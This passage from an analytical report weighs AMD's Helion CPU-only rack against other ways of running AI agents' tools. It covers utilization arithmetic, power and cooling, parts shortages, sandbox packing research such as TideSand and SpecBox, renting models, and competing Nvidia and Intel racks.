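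A five-point gain in utilization should also require far less than a full rack. In the earlier example, each GPU could handle 20 steps a second and had 24 host cores. If each step's tools need 2.4 core-seconds, those cores limit utilization to 50 percent. Raising the limit to 55 percent takes 2.4 more cores per GPU, or 1,728 for all 720 GPUs. Seven 256-core processors would supply them for about $164,000 at the budget's assumed price. Raising the limit to 100 percent would take 17,280 more cores, about half a Helion rack.

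At these prices a core costs about $91 and a GPU about $73,000, so fixing a real shortage of cores is nearly always worth the money. If an operator installs 32,768 cores and gains only five points, something else, such as GPU memory, has become the limit. Most of the new cores are sitting idle, and a few ordinary servers would have produced the same gain.

### Space, power and cooling

Helion's rack takes equipment 21 inches wide, while the classic data-center rack takes 19-inch equipment. Killian puts Helion's outside width at about 24 inches, which is also common for 19-inch racks, so floor space is a fairly minor problem. Tom's Hardware says the design is slightly wider and taller than a standard rack. An operator may have to check doors, lifts and overhead cable trays, and would need adapters to mount existing 19-inch equipment. Open Rack designs also feed servers direct current through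 a metal bar at the back, while most 19-inch servers plug into ordinary outlets, so electricians may have to change the electrical supply.

Operators who can install Helios would find most of this easy. Helios needs liquid cooling and a double-wide rack, so a hall that can house it is already specialized. Killian also notes that Nvidia's NVL72 GPU racks use the same family of rack standards as Helion, so many large GPU operators already have suitable space.

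Power is harder to plan for because AMD's launch presentation left it out, as Udinmwen noted. That leaves EconoTimes's unsourced ratings of about 120 kilowatts with liquid cooling and 60 with air. If these are right, one liquid-cooled Helion would need the power supply of twelve rack positions in a room that provides 10 kilowatts per rack. The air-cooled version would need about 3.3 cubic meters of cool air per second if the air warms by 15°C passing through.

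AMD and the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric have published a reference design for Helios that allows 246 kilowatts per AI rack. The analyst firm ABI Research says the design covers power distribution, cooling, floor layouts and simulations. ABI Research argues that a shortage of suitable facilities is limiting AI's growth as much as a shortage of chips.

At these ratings, a Helion uses about half as much power as a Helios. An operator building a new site could save power, since leaving out 0.91 of a Helios rack frees 224 kilowatts and the Helion uses 120. At a site with no spare power, the operator would have to give up half a Helios rack to power the Helion, which is 5 percent of the GPU capacity in the ten-rack example. Utilization would then have to rise from 50 to 52.6 percent to do the same work as before. At 55 percent, the site would do 4.6 percent more work instead of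 10 percent more.

AMD has recognized the general problem. In the description of one of its technical sessions, it calls power "the AI infrastructure cost nobody budgets for until it breaks the business case".

### Waiting for parts

Each full rack needs 128 of AMD's newest server processors. According to Converge Digest, these were in production by July, and AMD expected the major server makers and cloud companies to introduce them in the fourth quarter of 2026. Helion's buyers would therefore be ordering at the same time as other customers for the same chips.

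Memory is also scarce. AMD wrote in notes for another session that it "has rarely been in such short supply" and that the shortage was holding back customers' plans to replace servers. At 4 GB per core, a full Helion needs 131 terabytes, so every $10 increase in the price per gigabyte adds $1.3 million to the system's price, nearly three times the net gain in the budget above.

A delay also costs money. The $4.8 million saving comes to about $100,000 a month over four years, so the operator loses $600,000 of it if the CPU rack arrives six months after the GPUs. The delay is worse if the operator bought fewer GPUs because it was counting on the CPU rack, since utilization stays at 50 percent and the service is short of capacity until the rack arrives.

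### CPU racks can sit idle too

An operator that reduces waste on the GPUs can still create it on the CPUs. In *Held While Waiting* (2026), Sreenivasa measured customer-service agents on AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents. (Sreenivasa works for Amazon Web Services but did the study independently.) At each step, an agent waited a median of 2.7 seconds for the model and then computed for an estimated 5 to 40 milliseconds. AgentCore reserves a separate virtual machine for every conversation, so 1,000 conversations hold 1,000 virtual machines but keep only 2 to 15 cores busy.

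These agents are an extreme case because the benchmark software ran their tools for them. Coding agents use far more CPU time, but a company might well buy a CPU rack to run both kinds. If a Helion had 131 terabytes of memory and each virtual machine took 0.5 GB, as Sreenivasa assumes, the memory would be full at about 262,000 conversations, with between 2 and 12 percent of the cores busy.

This gets worse when a customer's program doesn't close its sessions. The conversations lasted 33 seconds on average, but AgentCore held the virtual machine for an unclosed session for another 15 minutes. In Sreenivasa's simulation, the same traffic then needed 28 times as many virtual machines. With AgentCore's largest default limit of 5,000 sessions, a customer could start about 150 conversations a second if the program closed them promptly, but only about 5 if it didn't. Customers can avoid this by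 adding one call at the end of each conversation.

Sharing virtual machines helps even more. When 64 simulated conversations shared each two-core machine, the number of machines fell from 1,008 to 17, and 99 percent of steps took at most 40 milliseconds longer. But with 256 conversations per machine and the highest estimate of CPU work, steps queued for seconds.

Sreenivasa counted what a cloud customer reserves. The operator of a Helion rack would be in the cloud provider's position and could pack idle virtual machines more tightly, so it would probably waste less than Sreenivasa's count suggests. The separate machines are also useful because conversations that share one program share its memory, and a crash in that program affects them all.

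Li and colleagues kept a separate container for each agent and shared only the hardware beneath. Their system, TideSand, holds back demanding tool calls with a proxy, a program that relays the agent's model traffic and can delay a reply. TideSand uses the agent's last three such calls to predict how many cores the next one will need. If memory runs short, it moves data to disk for agents waiting for the model, and reads it back before their next tool call. It had to stop and rerun fewer than 0.5 percent of calls.

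A 64-core server running a set of scientific tasks averaged 23 percent CPU use over six hours when it reserved each sandbox's full allocation. With TideSand, CPU use on the same tasks reached nearly 80 percent. A simpler method, which admitted new sandboxes whenever the server had spare capacity, kept the CPUs fully busy for an hour and slowed many tools. On a benchmark where agents make algorithms faster, that method changed the measured scores of identical finished programs by an average of 77 percent, compared with 4 percent under TideSand.

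The difference greatly affects the cost of CPU racks. The 1,728 cores in the earlier example are all in use. At 23 percent average use, the operator would have to buy about 7,500 cores, or 30 processors. At 75 percent, nine processors would be enough.

However, packing the CPUs tightly can undo some of the gain on the GPUs. While the proxy holds a reply, the agent's KV cache may still occupy GPU memory. If memory limits the GPU, adding one second to a ten-second step lowers utilization from 55 to 50 percent, which cancels all of the gain in the example.

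How much idle CPUs matter depends on the model. Sreenivasa calculated that, at published prices, hosting the customer-service agents cost a few percent as much as the model's tokens. On demanding command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that CPU and memory made up 16 percent of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol and 74 percent with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

That share may keep growing. Li and colleagues compared list prices for models above a fixed benchmark score and found that the cheapest released in July 2026 cost about one-fortieth as much per token as the cheapest from November 2025. Amazon's price for CPU capacity stayed about the same. These are customer prices, so they don't show exactly what the hardware costs. But if inference keeps getting cheaper, a given rise in GPU utilization will save less money per task, and wasted CPU capacity will become a larger part of the bill.

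### Running two pools of hardware

With separate racks, the operator has to forecast demand for GPUs and for agent execution separately. Sreenivasa recommends planning around the number of open sessions, which is the rate of new sessions multiplied by how long each stays open. At 30 new sessions a second, about 1,000 are open at once if each lasts 33 seconds, and about 28,000 if each lasts 933 seconds. CPU use would be almost the same in both cases, so an operator who monitored only CPU use could run out of room for sandboxes while the cores seemed idle.

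The right ratio between the pools also changes as GPUs get faster or the mix of agents shifts. AMD warns that planning around a single type of CPU can leave GPU hosts, sandboxes or ordinary business applications short of capacity.

Finding the cause of a slow agent takes more work when its parts run in different racks. If a step that usually takes 10 seconds takes 20, its tool may be waiting for a CPU core, its request may be waiting for a GPU, or a switch may be dropping data. To find out which, engineers need to label the step with the same identifier in both racks and keep the racks' clocks synchronized. Under TideSand, the agent can't tell whether the proxy is holding a reply or the model is slow, so users may complain about the model when the CPU rack is full.

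Sreenivasa found that timing the "model call" also counted the time the agent's own software spent preparing the request and reading the reply. Sreenivasa estimated that this hid most of the software's CPU use. An operator with the same kind of timer would attribute some of the CPU rack's work to the GPU rack.

Code that escapes from a sandbox on a GPU server is already on a machine that holds valuable models and other users' prompts. Running agents on a separate CPU rack removes this security risk, but the rack needs a connection to the model servers, which an attacker could try to use.

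The operator can block the sandboxes from contacting the model servers directly and allow only the control program to do so. This is harder when the control program runs inside the sandbox, as Claude Code did in the TideSand tests. In that case, a proxy outside the sandbox could hold the passwords and decide which requests to pass on. The operator has to set up these rules, test them and keep them correct as it adds racks.

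### Large and small operators

The same rise in utilization is worth far more to a hyperscaler than to a company with a few GPU servers. The table is based on an assumed rise in utilization from 50 to 55 percent and assumed spending of $2 million by each operator on scheduling software, security and integration.

| Operator | Cost of GPUs | GPU saving | $2 million as a share of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
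| 100 Helios racks | $525 million | $47.7 million | 4% |
| 10 Helios racks | $52.5 million | $4.8 million | 42% |
| Two GPU servers (assumed price) | $0.5 million | $45,000 | 4,400% |

The smallest company would spend less than $2 million, but $45,000 pays for only a few months of one engineer's time. It also has to buy whole servers, so it can't save a tenth of one. To manage with one GPU server instead of two, it would have to double its utilization, for example from 30 to 60 percent. More CPU cores won't do that if its GPUs are idle because it has too few users.

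A hyperscaler can also keep the CPU rack busier, because it has customers in many time zones and can give spare cores to other jobs. It probably has halls with liquid cooling, engineers who already manage large shared pools, and enough purchasing power to get a good price and an early delivery. For an operator like this, deployment costs are unlikely to erase a real five-point gain. The main risk is that the gain doesn't appear because something other than CPU cores is limiting the GPUs.

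The smaller company could consider the all-in-one Helion, which doesn't require connecting a separate CPU rack to its GPUs. It might buy one for convenience or to keep its data in-house, but for a company this size, the savings from keeping the GPUs busier would cover little of the price.

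## Can GPUs be kept busy without separate CPU racks?

GPUs can often be kept busy without separate CPU racks. An operator short of CPU cores can buy GPU servers with larger host CPUs, put CPU servers in the same cabinet as the GPUs, or schedule tools so they waste fewer cores. A company with too little work to fill its own GPUs can rent access to a model instead. A separate rack makes most sense when agents need far more cores than fit near the GPUs, or when many different workloads can share one pool.

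### Keeping CPUs close to the GPUs

The simplest fix is a host CPU with more cores. Each Helios tray has one CPU for four GPUs, so the operator can add cores only by choosing a different chip. Going from 96 to 256 cores, if AMD's partners offer that version, would raise K, the number of cores per GPU, from 24 to 64. In the earlier example, where each GPU can handle 20 steps a second, tools could then use up to 3.2 core-seconds per step, instead of 1.2, without making the GPU wait. At the assumed price of $91 per core, the 2,880 extra cores would add about $262,000 to the rack, or 5 percent of its price.

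The operator pays for those cores beside every GPU, including GPUs whose agents hardly use them. The host may also be slower, since AMD intends the 256-core chip for sandboxes and a high-frequency 96-core chip for GPU hosts, according to Converge Digest. A slower host can send work to the GPUs late, and the tools would still compete with the host's own work for cores.

Nvidia's newest GPU rack connects each Vera CPU directly to two Rubin GPUs. Vera has 88 cores, so each GPU gets 44, nearly twice as many as in a Helios with 96-core chips.

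AMD's all-in-one Helion puts CPU servers in the same cabinet as up to 16 GPUs. The agents' tools run on these servers instead of the host CPUs, so they don't slow the hosts down, and all the GPUs can share the servers' cores. If agents need 40 cores per GPU on average, 16 GPUs need 640 cores, which three 256-core processors could supply.

Even a pool this small gets most of the benefit of sharing. With the sandboxes from the earlier example, a pool that uses 640 cores on average needs a reserve of about 9 percent, compared with 40 percent for a very small pool and 2 percent for a very large one. Moving to a much larger pool would save this customer roughly 45 cores, too few to justify buying another rack.

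The cabinet's size becomes a problem when tools need a lot of CPU time. If every step included a test run of 60 core-seconds, keeping 16 such GPUs fully busy would take 19,200 cores, or 75 processors. That is more than half the processors in a full CPU-only Helion, and they are unlikely to fit beside the GPUs.

### When a short distance matters more than a shared pool

For agents that exchange text with the model, the distance to the next rack has almost no effect on speed. Distance matters more for tools that exchange large amounts of data with a GPU, such as those in Chang's document-search application, and for tools that run better on a GPU.

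*Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (Lu and Reda, 2026) timed 19 tools on a server with an AMD EPYC processor and an Nvidia workstation GPU. Eleven ran more than five times as fast on the GPU as on the CPU. The table shows five of the 19.

| Tool | Time on GPU | Time on CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the meaning of sentences (BERT) | 13 ms | 892 ms |
| Reading handwriting (TrOCR) | 176 ms | 1,386 ms |
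| Vector search | 18 ms | 43 ms |
| Combining document embeddings | 39 ms | 14 ms |
| Analyzing a server log | 641 ms | 638 ms |

An agent that relied on the first two tools would be much slower if they ran on a CPU-only rack. The rack could send that work to a GPU elsewhere, but the best place to run a tool can change with the load. In one test, Lu and Reda ran handwriting recognition, speech recognition, vector search and image resizing at the same time. With all four on the GPU, the job took 988 milliseconds. Moving only the vector search to the CPU made the search 78 percent slower, but the other tools sped up and the whole job took 812 milliseconds. A scheduler can easily move a tool this way within one server, because the data is already there.

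That move also frees GPU memory. In Lu and Reda's measurements, a single vector search took up about 3 GB of it, which a server running agents could use for KV caches instead.

So placing CPUs close to GPUs is more useful when tools and GPUs exchange many megabytes per step, or when a tool might run on either a CPU or a GPU. If agents send mostly text and their need for cores varies widely, as it does with coding agents, a shared pool of CPUs is more useful.

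### What better scheduling can recover

An operator can lose GPU time by starting too many tools at once, even with a fair number of cores. Raj and colleagues showed this with their web research agent, on the machine with 72 CPU cores and an H200 GPU. The agent summarizes web pages on the CPU, and then the model writes an answer on the GPU. (The team used saved copies of the pages, so the internet caused no delays.)

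The GPU works most efficiently with about 256 requests at a time, so the baseline admitted up to 256. But when that many requests compete for 72 CPU cores, the summarizers slow each other down and the GPU runs short of work. The team's method, CPU-Aware Overlapped Micro-Batching (COMB), admitted only 64 requests at once, with some using the CPU while others used the GPU.

At 13 new requests per second, the lower limit increased throughput by a factor of 1.7 and cut the median time from arrival to answer by a factor of 1.6. The paper's headline figure, a 3.9-fold reduction, covers the slowest requests and excludes the time they spent waiting for admission. A limit of 48 made that wait much longer, so an operator has to find the right limit for each mix of tools.

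The same team tested Mixed Agentic Scheduling (MAS), a method for services where some requests need tools and others need only the model. If such a service admits requests in order of arrival, a run of tool-heavy requests can fill every slot and block model-only requests even when the GPU has room for them. MAS reserves 64 of 224 slots for tool-heavy requests and 128 for model-only requests, and leaves 32 open to either. When a quarter of the requests were model-only, MAS cut the median latency of those requests by a factor of up to 2.37 on the 64-core machine with the RTX Pro 6000.

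Raj's team then paired the same type of GPU with a 16-core CPU. MAS cut the median latency of model-only requests to as little as a tenth of what it had been, but total throughput rose by at most 6 percent. Similarly, splitting a batch of 64 web research requests in two let the first half finish in 26 seconds instead of 52, but the whole batch still took 52. Scheduling can stop requests from obstructing one another, but once all 16 cores are constantly doing useful work, the operator needs more cores to raise throughput.

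### Preparing sandboxes and reusing results

While a sandbox starts up, the agent's KV cache sits unused in GPU memory. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) measured start-up times for 32 kinds of sandbox. Most took two to four seconds, and the heaviest took up to about 20.

SpecBox starts the sandbox while the model is still writing. It guesses which tool the model will call by scanning the reply for words associated with each tool and comparing the meaning of the text with what each tool does. It also learns which tools tend to follow one another, and can prepare one likely next tool while the current one runs. The sandbox runs no command until the model requests it, so a wrong guess only wastes memory and CPU time.

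Guessing early makes mistakes more likely. When one matching keyword was enough to start a sandbox, the keyword method chose the wrong tool in 20 of 100 runs. Requiring two keywords reduced the errors to 5, and requiring three reduced them to 3, but waiting for the third keyword left less time to prepare. Two keywords gave the shortest average wait, 0.32 seconds.

The team replayed recorded agent sessions on a 16-core server. At 20 requests a second, the slowest 1 percent of sessions took at least 88.7 seconds with SpecBox, compared with 257.2 seconds when sandboxes started on demand. SpecBox's memory use peaked at 49.4 GiB, about 22 percent more than with on-demand starts but well below the 80.6 GiB needed to keep every sandbox running. SpecBox also reuses earlier tool results, so starting sandboxes early may not explain the whole speedup.

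One of the other remedies Chang and colleagues tried was to stop small jobs from waiting behind large ones on the GPU. Embedding a short question took 5.6 milliseconds on its own, but 200 milliseconds when the same service was busy with long documents. In an application that decides whether to look something up before answering, the team gave each kind of task its own service without adding GPUs. Average latency was 40 percent lower than with shared services at half of peak throughput, 38 percent lower at 70 percent of peak and 29 percent lower at 90 percent. However, a GPU reserved for one kind of task may sit idle when there are few such tasks.

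Moving idle sandboxes out of memory during long model calls, as described earlier, cut average memory use by a factor of 4.6 but peak use by a factor of only 2.1. An operator has to buy enough memory for the peak, so it could buy about half as much.

The team also tested storing search results for ten minutes, using a day of records from a commercial question-answering agent. This eliminated 35.2 percent of redundant searches, or about 19 percent of all searches, and saved 27 hours of waiting. The effect on GPUs would be small. If a ten-second step includes a 1.35-second search, avoiding a fifth of the searches shortens the average step by about a quarter of a second. The operator also has to accept results up to ten minutes old and keep one customer's private results from reaching another.

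Unlike these remedies, summarizing a long transcript makes the KV cache itself smaller. Agent software can ask the model for a summary and replace the transcript with it. Chang's team found 3,170 such summaries in the records of 35,037 coding sessions, and 99 percent of them shortened the transcript by more than 70 percent. That frees a lot of GPU memory, but a summary took 156 seconds on average and may leave out something the agent needs later.

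Most of these methods would also help an operator who buys a separate CPU rack.

| Remedy | What it relieves | Use with a separate CPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting how many tools run at once | CPU cores | Yes, with a higher limit for the larger pool |
| Separate places for tool-heavy and model-only requests | Queues for admission | Yes, if both kinds pass through one queue |
| Separate services for small and large GPU tasks | GPU queues | Yes, in the inference rack |
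| Starting sandboxes early | Start-up delay | Yes, and Zhang's team tested it with a remote model |
| Moving idle sandboxes out of memory | Sandbox memory | Yes, preferably to disks in the CPU rack |
| Storing search results | Outside services | Yes |
| Summarizing transcripts | GPU memory | Yes, since the KV caches stay with the GPUs |

One part of SpecBox requires the control program and the sandbox to be on the same machine, because it passes large tool outputs through shared memory. Helion's design allows this, since both can run in the CPU rack. An operator who applies these remedies first will also have a better idea of how many more CPU cores they need.

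### Renting the model instead

A company that calls a model through a cloud service already runs its agents apart from the GPUs. Zhang and colleagues ran their SpecBox tests this way, with sandboxes on their own server and a Qwen model on Alibaba's cloud. Hong's coding agents and most of Chang's applications worked the same way. An ordinary internet connection was enough for these tasks. This supports Chauhan's point, reported by Thomas, that Helion reflects an existing division of work.

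It doesn't show that separation keeps GPUs busier, because customers can't see how busy the provider's GPUs are. But the provider has an advantage because it can fill each GPU with requests from many customers. The customer pays for tokens and leaves the provider to deal with idle hardware.

Suppose a provider keeps its GPUs 60 percent busy and adds a 50 percent markup to its costs. The customer then pays 2.5 times what the same work would cost, before markup, on a GPU that was always busy. A company that keeps its own GPUs only 20 percent busy pays five times that baseline cost, so renting would halve its bill. Owning becomes cheaper once utilization passes 40 percent, assuming the company pays the same as the provider for hardware, power and staff.

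Renting also means accepting the provider's rules, including how long it keeps KV caches. In the coding service that Chang's team studied, caches expired after five minutes, while most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. As a result, 59.4 percent of sessions lost their cache at least once. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, the team estimated that rebuilding caches accounted for 31.5 percent of total cost. A company with its own GPUs could keep caches longer if it had the memory. A company whose prompts can't leave its premises might also have to own its GPUs.

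### AMD's 43 percent saving

Companies can also combine rented and local models. AMD's IT department runs open-weight models on EPYC processors and MI350P GPUs, and software routes each request to either a local model or a frontier model. In July 2026, Dan McNamara said that this setup had cut the department's token costs by 43 percent and that responses were up to three times as fast for work that stayed local, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026).

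This saving comes from using cheaper models for part of the work. If local tokens cost 14 percent as much as frontier tokens, sending half of them to the local model lowers the bill by 43 percent. The saving is the same whether the agents' tools run on the GPU host, in the next rack or in another city. Helion's built-in token router could produce a similar saving, but so could routing software on an ordinary server.

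McNamara's figure is hard to apply elsewhere without knowing what share of requests stayed local, whether the local cost included the hardware, and how well the cheaper models did the work. Fierce Network cautioned that AMD's performance comparisons at the event came from its own benchmarks.

Routing can keep a company's own GPUs busier by sending them work that would otherwise go to the cloud. But one model generally can't use another's KV cache, so when a session switches models partway through, the new model has to process the whole transcript. Routing whole tasks, or short side jobs such as condensing an error log, therefore makes more sense than switching back and forth at every step.

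### What Nvidia and Intel are selling

AMD's main rivals also announced dense CPU racks for agents in 2026, and both did so before Helion.

| | AMD Helion, CPU-only | Nvidia Vera CPU Rack | Intel Xeon 6+ rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | up to 32,768 | up to 22,528 | 36,864 |
| Cooling | air or liquid | liquid | liquid |
| Power | about 120 kW with liquid cooling (unsourced) | 64–115 kW for the processors alone | about 100 kW |

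Nvidia describes its rack much as AMD describes its own. The rack holds up to 256 Vera processors, would run more than 22,500 sandboxes at once, and goes alongside Nvidia's GPU racks. The power range in the table is based on the 250 to 450 watts Nvidia lists for each processor.

Nvidia was also further along with deliveries. It delivered the first Vera CPU systems in May, starting with Anthropic, though not necessarily as full racks. Nvidia said Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would sell stand-alone Vera servers, with systems available from the fall. A customer can therefore buy separate CPU capacity for agents without buying a whole rack.

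AMD and Nvidia disagree about which cores agents need. AMD emphasizes having many cores to run sandboxes. Nvidia argues that extra cores can't shorten a single agent's step, and that each core should be as fast as possible because every step depends on the one before. Nvidia is right about tools that use one core, but thousands of agents can keep many slower cores busy. Adiletta's measurements also suggest that typical tasks gain only modestly from faster cores.

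In April, Intel (2026) and the chipmaker SambaNova announced a design that uses GPUs for prefill, SambaNova chips for decode and Xeon processors as "host and action CPUs". By June, the cloud company Vector Core Compute was running such a system in Los Angeles, with Together AI as its first commercial customer. Intel said that the Xeons there handle both orchestration and execution, but didn't say whether they had racks of their own.

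At the same June event, Intel presented the 36,864-core rack as a way to host as many agents as possible. Foxconn also planned a CPU-dense version of a rack combining Xeon and SambaNova chips, but Intel described that version as suited to data processing and low-cost inference. In August, Intel stressed the opposite approach, "tightly integrating" general-purpose processors with accelerators.

All three companies are betting that agents will need many more CPU cores. They are less committed to a particular location for those cores, since each also offers or promotes designs that keep CPUs and accelerators close together. All three would profit from selling more CPUs in either arrangement. None of these announcements compares GPU utilization with and without a separate CPU rack.
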